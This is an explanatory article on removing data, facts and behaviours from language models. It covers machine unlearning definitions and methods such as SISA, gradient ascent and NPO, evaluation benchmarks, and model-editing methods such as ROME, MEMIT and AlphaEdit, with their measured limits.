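# Unlearning, Model Editing, Concept Erasure, Representation Engineering and Refusal Training: Separate Research Communities Working on Removal from AI Models

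## What it means to remove something from a language model

Removing something from a language model means changing a trained model so that it no longer contains particular information, produces particular text or behaves in a particular way, while its other abilities stay the same. People may want this because the training text included a private phone number or a copyrighted novel, because a fact is out of date, or because the model repeats a prejudice or gives instructions for making something dangerous. Training a new model without the unwanted material would solve some of these problems, but it is expensive, and finding every relevant passage is a lot of work, so researchers look for ways to change the existing model. Machine unlearning, model editing, concept erasure, representation engineering and refusal training are five research communities that do this, and they disagree about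 what counts as success.

### Weights, activations and training

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one at a time. It computes each new token using a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each position separately. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers of its own, adds the products and passes on a result.

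A model's weights are its fixed numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them, and they are the same whether the model is translating a recipe or doing algebra. Activations are the results that neurons and layers pass on, and the model computes them anew for every text.

An experiment by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, makes the difference concrete. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, had the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin. The researchers then damped the activations that stood for Texas and switched on those that stood for California, and the model answered Sacramento. Nobody had touched a weight, so the change lasted only as long as the intervention did. (The insides of a model are not usually this legible. The team got satisfying insight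 from its method on about a quarter of the prompts it tried.)

The weights get their values in training, which begins with pretraining on an enormous collection of text, trillions of tokens for a large model. At each position in the text, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The model learns facts about Paris because they help it predict text that mentions Paris, not because anyone enters them directly. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights in the same way on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or polite refusals. This stage shapes much of the model's manner, but most of its knowledge comes from pretraining.

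A language model's weights can store only a limited amount of knowledge. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate by the researchers Allen-Zhu and Li of roughly two bits per weight. At that rate, a model with eight billion weights can hold about 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes, which is far less than its training text takes up. The model therefore cannot keep copies of most of that text, though it does memorise some passages almost word for word.

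### Why there is no entry to delete

If a database stores Susan's phone number in a row, an administrator can delete that row. A language model has no such row, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues. Training on a sentence that contains the number makes many tiny adjustments to the model's weights, and training on every other sentence adjusts the same weights.

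In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how far a single fact spreads across a model's layers. They gave a model a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Then, in some of the layers, they overwrote the activations at Merkel's name with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers. The layers that were still needed at the end formed a minimal route to the fact. Counting the input step, the average route took about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and many routes skipped layers. In more than 80% of cases, the search also found a second, longer route to the same answer. It is unclear whether a model ever uses the second route without intervention, but blocking only the main route may leave the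 model able to retrieve the fact.

Whether a model appears to have lost a fact can also depend on the question format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found small groups of model components that supported one fact in one question format. In one set of tests, on the official languages of countries, switching off such a group cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. So a model could fail an open question about a country's language and still pick the right answer from a list of four. The researchers warn that an edit or an unlearning method aimed at one format may leave the fact intact in others.

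Some evidence counts against the idea that knowledge is spread throughout a model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single neurons tied to single people and places. When they reversed and tripled the activation of the neuron they matched to Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump hardly changed. The intervention produced an entity-specific loss for 131 of the 200 well-known entities they tried, though the effect was weaker in other models. These results conflict less with the layer measurements than they first seem to, because the neurons sit mostly in the earliest layers and seem to register who the text is about, and later layers can then supply the particular facts. Yona and colleagues call these neurons access points. Blocking the Obama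 neuron suppresses everything about him at once, so it doesn't help when the request concerns a single fact, and it leaves the weights in later layers unchanged.

Removal is also difficult because each weight serves many purposes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents concepts as directions that overlap slightly. If a layer's activations at one position form a list of *d* numbers, at most *d* directions can be at right angles to one another, so the layer could hold only *d* concepts without overlap. Slight overlaps let it hold far more, and they do limited harm because any one text involves only a few of the concepts. Measurements on four families of open models, cited in *Predictable Confabulations*,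 found squared overlaps that shrink in proportion to 1/*d*. For a list of 4,096 numbers, that suggests each direction typically overlaps by about 1/64 with a very large number of others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) likewise found that language models behave as a toy model with strong superposition predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, still lists superposition as a hypothesis. If it is correct, suppressing one concept slightly disturbs others in ways that are hard to predict.

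Some knowledge is harder to remove than other knowledge. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes car accidents in Palo Alto as easy to remove, the identity of the US president as harder, and the fact that the sun rises every day as harder still. The more fundamental a fact is, the more other facts depend on it, so removing it thoroughly would have to damage more of them.

### Five possible targets

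Someone who asks for a removal may have one of five quite different things in mind.

The narrowest target for removal is the influence of only the documents on a specific list. For example, Susan wants the file with her phone number to have no influence on the model.

A fact is a less well-defined target for removal than a document, because it need not appear in any single document. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model trained on one document that mentions Carlos going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that mentions Susan living in Philadelphia. The model may be able to output that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even though no document contains that fact.

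Concepts, such as gender, toxicity, Cubism and Spiderman, are even broader. Bogen and colleagues point out that an image model might still produce something that looks like Spiderman even if its developer removed every copyrighted picture of him from the training data.

It is doubtful that a capability, such as writing working attack code or planning a chemical synthesis, can be traced to a specific set of documents. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of detecting edges in images, which a model might learn from almost any of its training examples. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add that a model may rebuild a lost capability from harmless knowledge it kept. They regard this as a basic limit on unlearning as a safety measure, and think the method is much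 better suited to privacy, where the data to be removed are specific and identifiable.

The last target is a behaviour, meaning what a model does with its knowledge, such as flattering people, insulting them, or helping with requests it should refuse. Somebody has to decide what the behaviour includes. For example, a model that must not help with bombs could withhold only step-by-step instructions, or much of ordinary chemistry as well. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", argues that where to draw this line is a policy question that cannot be answered with a dataset.

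In practice, these targets are easily confused because most methods work from examples. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for a request about a person, a book or a bias. Researchers collect or write some texts on the subject and use the method to remove those texts. They then have to check whether the effect extends to the rest of the subject. To avoid the confusion, Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for undoing the effect of given examples and keeping "unlearning" for removing everything that the examples represent.

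### Unable to answer, or disposed not to

Two models may both reply that they cannot help when asked about a dangerous chemical. One has nothing in its weights from which it could work out an answer, while the other could answer but has been fine-tuned to decline. Nobody can tell them apart from that reply alone.

This difference between being unable to answer and being disposed not to applies to all five targets. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) contrasts methods that erase knowledge by altering the weights with methods that detect unwanted requests and refuse them, typically leaving the weights alone. Where the change is made is only a rough guide to the difference, though, because fine-tuning can also write a refusal into the weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, accordingly hold that neither a refusal nor a change to the weights is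 enough to establish removal.

An extreme case is to instruct a model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. Liu observes that this works best for things the model knows well, since it has to know what to avoid. It would be self-defeating for an obscure person's home address, because the instruction would have to contain the address.

A removal request does not always require making the model incapable of something. If the worry is that members of the public will ask a chatbot harmful questions, reliable refusal may be enough, at least while the chatbot's owner controls all access to it. But a demand to delete personal data may have nothing to do with what the model says, as Bogen and colleagues note, and withholding the data while keeping them in the model does not obviously satisfy it. Suppression means stopping a capability from showing while its source stays in the model. Distinguishing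 suppression from removal requires trying to recover the lost knowledge.

### Five communities and one example

Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection regulation. Typically, a person asks a company to delete their data and undo its effect on a model.

Model editing aims to correct facts in a model that are wrong or out of date, without retraining it. For example, if a company has a new chief executive but the model still names the old one, an edit should make it give the new name.

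People usually use concept erasure to address a bias. For example, a model that sorts job applications may encode the applicant's gender in its activations, and the aim is to change the activations so that gender can't be recovered from them. Researchers in a related branch try to keep a concept out of the images or text that a model generates.

Representation engineering works on activations while the model runs. Researchers try to find an unwanted internal state, such as a pattern of activations that tends to accompany false statements, and then weaken it.

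In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on harmful questions paired with the replies they want, until it declines new questions of the same kind.

The methods overlap, but it is harder to say whether the goals do. A small example helps distinguish the goals. A developer trains a model on 1,000 documents. Fifty of them describe an invented crop pest, including what it looks like, which plants it eats and how farmers get rid of it. Since the pest does not exist, all the model's information about it comes from those 50 documents. The developer then receives a removal request that names 10 of the 50.

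The forget set is the set of examples given to a method to specify what to remove, here the 10 named documents. The retain set is the set of examples the method uses to keep everything else in the model intact. On the plainest reading, these are the other 990 documents, 40 of which are also about the pest. Real requests are often vaguer and may name no documents at all. Even the request in this example doesn't specify what should happen to the model's knowledge of the pest, and the answer differs for each of the goals defined in the following sections.

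## Unlearning: matching a model that never saw the data

Machine unlearning, in its original sense, has the most exact goal of the five communities. After a deletion request, the developer should end up with a model that could have come from training without the deleted data. Data deletion means removing the influence of specific training examples so that the model matches the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on everything else. By this definition, a model that still answers questions about the deleted documents may have unlearned them perfectly, because the retrained reference might answer those questions too.

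### From search results to model weights

In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people could ask search engines to drop certain links about them, and by October of that year Google had removed 171,183 links. Cao and Yang (2015) cited this figure in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, which coined the term "machine unlearning". They argued that deleting a record is not enough if a system has already learned from it. For example, after a friend borrowed a lab member's laptop and searched for the quiz show Jeopardy!, the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search. Cao and Yang also wanted a way to repair malware detectors after an attacker had slipped misleading examples into the training data.

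Their method works best for systems that learn by counting. Suppose a spam filter was trained on 1,000 spam messages, 300 of which contain the word "prize". To unlearn one of those 300, the filter subtracts one from each count, which leaves 299 out of 999, and recomputes its probabilities. Retraining without the message would give exactly the same filter. For one malware detector, unlearning an example took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. To check the result, Cao and Yang gave the same inputs to the unlearned system and a retrained one and measured how often their predictions agreed, whether or not the predictions were correct.

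A neural network has no such counts. Each training step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier steps, so leaving out one document would change every later step. Cao and Yang suggested training the finished model further, without the unwanted example. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues objected that for deep networks the result can end up arbitrarily far from a model retrained without that example.

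The EU wrote the right to be forgotten into its General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Under Article 17, people can have an organisation erase their personal data on any of six grounds, such as withdrawing their consent. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some research. According to the European Data Protection Board, erasure is among the rights people exercise most often under the regulation.

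Article 17 does not mention trained models, and people disagree about what it requires of them. The legal scholars Juliussen and colleagues, quoted in *Short paper* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the legal and technical literature, argue that people can demand full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. The French regulator CNIL disagrees. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), it calls retraining the most effective remedy but lets developers weigh the cost. For example, the developer of a large language model may in principle refuse a public figure's erasure request. If an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim, however, the developer must in principle find a solution, such as filtering the model's output. In draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) accepts that developers cannot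 easily delete personal data from a trained model. It adds that unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can guarantee deletion.

### Exact and approximate deletion

Training twice on the same documents gives two different models, because the weights start at random values and the documents arrive in random order. An unlearned model therefore can't be expected to have the same weights as a model retrained without the deleted data. Bourtoule and colleagues compare probabilities instead. Unlearning is exact if every possible model is as likely to result from training on everything and then unlearning as from training without the deleted data.

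Let $D$ be the full training set, $F$ the forget set, and $D \setminus F$ everything in $D$ except $F$. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model $A(D)$. Exact unlearning requires that $U(A(D), F, D)$ have the same probability distribution as $A(D \setminus F)$.

That is a lot to ask of a large model, so most researchers settle for a distribution that is close. A common definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from Neel and colleagues, uses two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$ (delta). For every set $R$ of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

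$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), F, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), F, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] + \delta$$

Here $\Pr[\ldots \in R]$ is the probability that a procedure produces a model in $R$. For example, $R$ could be all the models that give Susan's phone number when asked for it. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small extra difference. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. Then if 1% of retrained models give Susan's number, between 0.90% and 1.11% of unlearned models may do so. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the definition is the same as the exact one.

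The inequalities come from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can affect the model. Bourtoule and colleagues reject it as a form of unlearning because each example can still have some influence, and a limit of zero would stop the model learning anything. Under the approximate definition, however, a model trained with differential privacy already meets the standard for any one example. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that its developer could respond to a single deletion request by doing nothing, although the guarantee weakens as the number of deleted examples grows.

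Neither definition can be checked by inspecting one finished model, so a proof of deletion has to be about the procedure that produced it. Different datasets can lead to the same weights, so closeness to a target model does not show that the deleted data no longer have an effect, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*.

### Why the model may still know about the pest

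In the crop-pest example, the removal request names 10 of the 50 documents about the pest. Retraining the reference model would still use the other 40. If most of those mention that the pest eats barley, the reference model will be able to state that fact, and a correctly unlearned model should be able to as well.

Now suppose that only one document mentions that farmers get rid of the pest with vinegar, and it is among the 10. The reference model was not trained on that document, so it could only guess the method. The unlearned model should guess no more accurately than the reference model.

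Triantafillou and colleagues capture the difference with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on it, minus the probability that it gets it right after training on everything else. With made-up numbers, the score might be 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 for a document about barley and 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87 for the vinegar document. Data deletion should remove only what the model could not have learned from the remaining data. If all 10 documents repeated what the other 40 contain, the developer could leave the model almost unchanged and still be close to the reference. A model that refused every question about the pest would be much further from it.

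This may not be what the person making the request wanted. If they wanted the model to know nothing about the pest, the forget set would have to include all 50 documents. Finding them all is easy in a collection of 1,000 documents that the developer knows completely, but much harder in trillions of tokens of web text. *Position* would reserve the word "unlearning" for requests that name exact documents, the opposite of what Triantafillou and colleagues propose.

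### Retraining only the part that saw the data

Bourtoule and colleagues found a way to do exact unlearning with less computation, provided the developer prepares for it before training. They call the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated.

Suppose the developer of the pest model divides the 1,000 documents at random into 10 shards of 100 and trains a separate model on each shard. Within a shard, the developer adds the documents in five slices of 20, saving the weights before each new slice. The 10 models then answer each question by vote. If someone asks to delete a document in the fourth slice of the seventh shard, the developer returns to the weights saved before that slice, removes the document and retrains from there. The other nine models weren't trained on the document, so they can stay as they are.

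With $S$ shards of $R$ slices each, SISA cuts the retraining for a single request by a factor of up to $(R+1)S/2$, which is 30 in this example. The saving shrinks quickly as requests increase. Ten documents chosen at random would fall into six or seven of the 10 shards on average, and the developer would have to retrain at least part of each of those models. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once requests outnumber shards by about three to one.

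The more serious drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model that had already learned from other images reduced the drop to about two points, but the guarantee does not cover those images.

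For large language models, Xu and colleagues consider full retraining and SISA too expensive in most cases. SISA also doesn't work on a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Qiu and colleagues describe versions that leave the pretrained model unchanged and apply SISA only to small components added during fine-tuning. These versions can exactly delete a document used in fine-tuning, but not one used in pretraining.

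### Running training backwards

Most unlearning methods for language models therefore start from the finished model and fine-tune it. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient ascent adjusts them in the opposite direction on the forget set, so that the model predicts those texts worse. It is equivalent to minimising

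$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set. The hope is that reversing the steps will roughly undo what the model learned from these texts.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that using gradient ascent on its own soon reduced a model's performance on other tasks to zero and made it produce gibberish. The model's resemblance to the retrained reference improved briefly and then collapsed too, since a model that has never read a document doesn't write gibberish when asked about it.

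The collapse has two causes. First, the loss has no minimum. As a text's probability approaches zero, its logarithm heads towards minus infinity, so making the text less likely always lowers the loss further. Second, the steps don't get smaller. In a simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the update to the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. In ordinary training, the updates shrink as *p* rises towards 1 and the model settles, but in gradient ascent *p* falls towards 0, so the updates are largest when the model has already forgotten the answer. Because a language model uses the same weights for other tasks, these updates soon damage its performance on them too.

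Gradient difference adds a second term that rewards the model for still predicting the retain set well. In the notation of Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, the combined loss is

$$L = L_{GA} + \lambda L_{r}$$

where $L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much weight it gets. Some developers instead use an $L_r$ that penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on the retain set. Either way, the extra term limits the damage, but the first term still has no minimum, and the two can pull the same weights in opposite directions. This would happen with the crop pest. The forget term would make it less likely that the model writes about the pest eating barley, while the 40 remaining documents in the retain set would make it more likely.

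Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), changes the forget term itself. It adapts a technique for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO treats each text in the forget set as the worse answer and leaves out the better one. Its loss is

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

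Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning, not the retrained reference, so the fraction, $r$, is the text's current probability divided by its original one. It starts at 1, and as it falls towards zero, the loss falls towards its minimum, which is also zero. Differentiating the loss shows that each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. The multiplier starts at 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta$ set to 1, it drops to about 0.02 for a text that has become a hundred times less likely. With smaller values of $\beta$, the multiplier shrinks more slowly as $r$ falls, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

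Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. In their 2024 experiments, NPO combined with a retain term was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half of a fine-tuning dataset, while earlier methods had struggled to forget a tenth. But NPO only controls how far the model moves. Its formula does not include the retrained reference, so whether the unlearned model ends up near it has to be tested.

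### Testing against the reference

Membership inference is one way to test for deletion. A tester tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Models tend to assign unusually high probability to texts they were trained on. If unlearning has worked, the tester should do no better against the unlearned model than against the retrained reference. An unusually low probability could also reveal that the model was once trained on the text, so unlearning should not aim to push the probability as low as possible.

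In TOFU (2024), Maini and colleagues make the comparison practical by using a small amount of invented data. They fine-tuned a model on biographies of 200 fictitious authors, of whom 1%, 5% or 10% must be unlearned. Making the reference model then requires only repeating the fine-tuning without those authors. For each question about a forgotten author, the tester computes a truth ratio for each model. *Position* describes this ratio as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer relative to incorrect alternatives. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two models' distributions of ratios and calculates how likely a gap that large would be if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. If such a gap would be very unlikely, the unlearned model has failed. Otherwise, the test has not detected a difference, though one may still exist.

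MUSE, by Shi and colleagues, has six criteria. The unlearned model must not reproduce the deleted text word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal through membership inference that it trained on the text. It must also keep its other abilities, handle large forget sets and withstand a series of unlearning requests. MUSE includes a retrained model but, according to *Position*, uses it unevenly. The tester compares the unlearned model directly with the retrained one for membership inference. For reproduced text and knowledge, the tester instead measures how much the unlearned model's replies overlap with the correct ones, and less overlap counts as better. By this measure, the pest model that refuses to discuss barley would beat the one that matches the reference.

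RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, has no retrained reference model. Its targets are real public figures who appear in models' pretraining data, so a reference would require pretraining a new model without the text about them. Testers instead use fill-in-the-blank prompts, questions, membership inference and adversarial prompts to check whether the model still reveals the knowledge. *Position* therefore classes RWKU, like the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP, as a test of suppression.

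### How close current methods come

Recent work gives little reason to think that fine-tuning methods reproduce the retrained reference. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who found that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO no longer produced the deleted wording but could still paraphrase it. Lowering the probability of one sentence has to raise the probability of others, and the nearest alternatives often mean the same thing. Producing these paraphrases is a failure if the fact appeared only in the forget set, as with the vinegar, but could be right if the reference would also have learned the fact from other documents.

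Ren and colleagues report growing evidence that methods intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it. According to Xu and colleagues, a model can have accuracy scores similar to the reference model's and still leak what it was supposed to forget. According to Graßhoff and colleagues, unlearned models also typically perform worse than retrained ones, and the gap may widen exponentially as developers remove more data. It is also unclear how many successive unlearning requests a model can handle before it becomes unstable.

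Even a perfect match would not always protect the person who asked for deletion. Graßhoff and colleagues describe attacks by someone who can query the model both before and after unlearning. The difference between the two versions indicates what the developer removed, and in some experiments attackers could reconstruct the deleted data from it. This can happen even with exact unlearning, because the attacker can still compare the new model with the old one.

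Nobody will ever measure the gap to the reference for most large language models, because retraining costs too much and outside auditors usually have no access to the training data. Qiu and colleagues therefore restate the goal without a reference, as a model that no longer memorises the forget set's content and preserves everything else. This is easier to test, but it doesn't settle what should happen to the barley, which appears in both the 10 documents to be forgotten and the 40 to be kept.

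## Model editing: replacing one answer with another

Model editing starts with a question and the answer the model should now give, such as the name of a company's new chief executive. The developer doesn't need to know which documents the model learned the old name from. Researchers judge the edit only by the edited model's answers, not by how closely it matches a retrained model.

Let $f$ be the model before the edit and $f'$ the model after it. Let $y^*$ be the new answer, and let $S$ be the scope of the edit, meaning all the inputs whose answer should change. An ideal edit satisfies

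$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } x \in S \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \notin S \end{cases}$$

The scope $S$ is the difficult part. A developer usually supplies a single question, but $S$ has to include every rewording of it, and perhaps other questions whose answers depend on the same fact.

### Three measures of success

Suppose a developer edits a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A false fact makes a good test because the model initially assigns it a low probability, so the model can't pass unless the edit has changed it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts for this purpose. Later researchers have mostly kept its three main measures.

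Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one in the sentence used for the edit. For example, "Rome" must be more probable than "Paris" as the next word after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Generalization is the same comparison for rewordings, such as "To visit the Eiffel Tower, tourists travel to". Specificity concerns neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true. The Louvre is also in Paris, so "Paris" must remain more probable than "Rome" for the Louvre.

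It is easy to do well on some of these measures by failing another, as Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, show:

| GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

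Plain fine-tuning changed related facts along with the target, as if moving one Paris landmark to Rome had moved almost all the others too. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the model protected the related facts, but the model then often failed to apply the new fact when the wording changed. The researchers' own method, ROME, largely avoided both problems.

All three measures compare only two probabilities. A model that gave "Rome" 40% and "Paris" 39% would pass the efficacy test. ROME's margin averaged about 99 percentage points, but this still describes only the model's final output for one sentence.

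### How ROME writes a new fact

Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added random noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought back the right answer, a procedure they call causal tracing. Across 1,000 facts, restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, mostly through the blocks of neurons.

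ROME (rank-one model editing) treats one of these blocks as a store of keys and values. The first of the block's two weight matrices helps turn the incoming activations into a list of numbers $k$, the key, which identifies the subject. The second, $W$, turns the key into another list, the value $v = Wk$, which later layers use as information about the subject.

To move the Eiffel Tower, ROME first computes the tower's key, $k_*$. The key varies a little with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over 50 short random openings. Next, it searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the block's normal output. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", because the same value carries other information about the tower. No weights have changed so far. In the last step, ROME replaces $W$ with

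$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that the layer computes for a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$, so the tower's key now retrieves the new value. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

The same formula determines what happens to the Louvre. For any other key $k$, the value changes by

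$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

If $C$ were the identity matrix and all keys had length one, the fraction would be the overlap between the two keys. A Louvre key with an overlap of 0.1 would receive a tenth of the tower's change, which may be too little to alter the answer. The factor $C^{-1}$ improves on this by shifting the change away from directions that many other keys use.

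Because the key comes from the subject, an edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Thousands of edits

ROME handles one fact at a time and requires the new value to be exact. MEMIT, which the same group introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), drops the second requirement. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT only makes the total squared error small, which allows it to solve for many facts at once. The update to a layer, as given in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), is

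$$\Delta = (M - WK)\,K^{\top}(C + KK^{\top})^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the keys of the edited facts and the columns of $M$ are their new values. The matrix $C$ again stands for the existing keys and holds the change back. MEMIT also divides the work among several layers. It could make about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods.

Damage still builds up when edits come one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT by editing 2,000 facts in GPT-J one by one. Specificity fell continuously, as it had with ROME, although MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME did.

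AlphaEdit, introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024), restricts where the change can go. Let $K_0$ contain the keys of a sample of facts to preserve. These keys make almost no use of some directions. AlphaEdit computes a projection $P$ onto those unused directions, so that $PK_0 = 0$, and then allows only updates of the form $\Delta P$. It follows that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the layer's output for the preserved keys stays the same however large the edit is.

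In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced the method's main scores and then tested its limits. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, efficacy was 99% and generalization 93%, but specificity had dropped from 89% to 69%. The guarantee applies only to the keys in the sample, which may not include many neighbours' keys. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was just under 50% in all four models they tested, about what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. GPT-J's efficacy was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, but it is unclear whether the model recovered or the measurement was faulty.

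Other abilities also declined. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at distinguishing questions it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous, even though none of the edits concerned refusal. AlphaEdit failed altogether on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are arranged or rescaled differently. The edited models also tended to write incoherent text, even when their efficacy scores were excellent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

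### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

ROME is based on the idea that a developer should find where the model stores a fact and change it there. Meng and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2 XL. Edits generalized best at layer 18, close to layer 15, where causal tracing had its strongest average effect.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the claim on each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. In layer 6, the correlation between how strongly causal tracing located a fact there and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13), whereas the claim predicts a positive one. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The best layers to edit are therefore the same for nearly every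 fact, wherever tracing locates it.

Hase and colleagues thought tracing might be more useful for erasing a fact than for replacing it. They tested erasure and several other variants with four editing methods, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

They tentatively suggest that an edit overrides the stored fact. Information about a subject builds up over many layers, and a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. This fits the later finding by Hochman and colleagues that models often have a second route to the same fact. If their explanation is right, a successful edit is poor evidence that the developer has changed the weights that held the old answer.

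### Facts that should change too

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy and no longer near the Seine. These consequences belong in the scope of the edit, but none of the three measures tests them. Generalization covers only rewordings, and specificity covers only neighbouring facts that should not change. A model could get full marks for placing the tower in Rome while still answering that it is in France.

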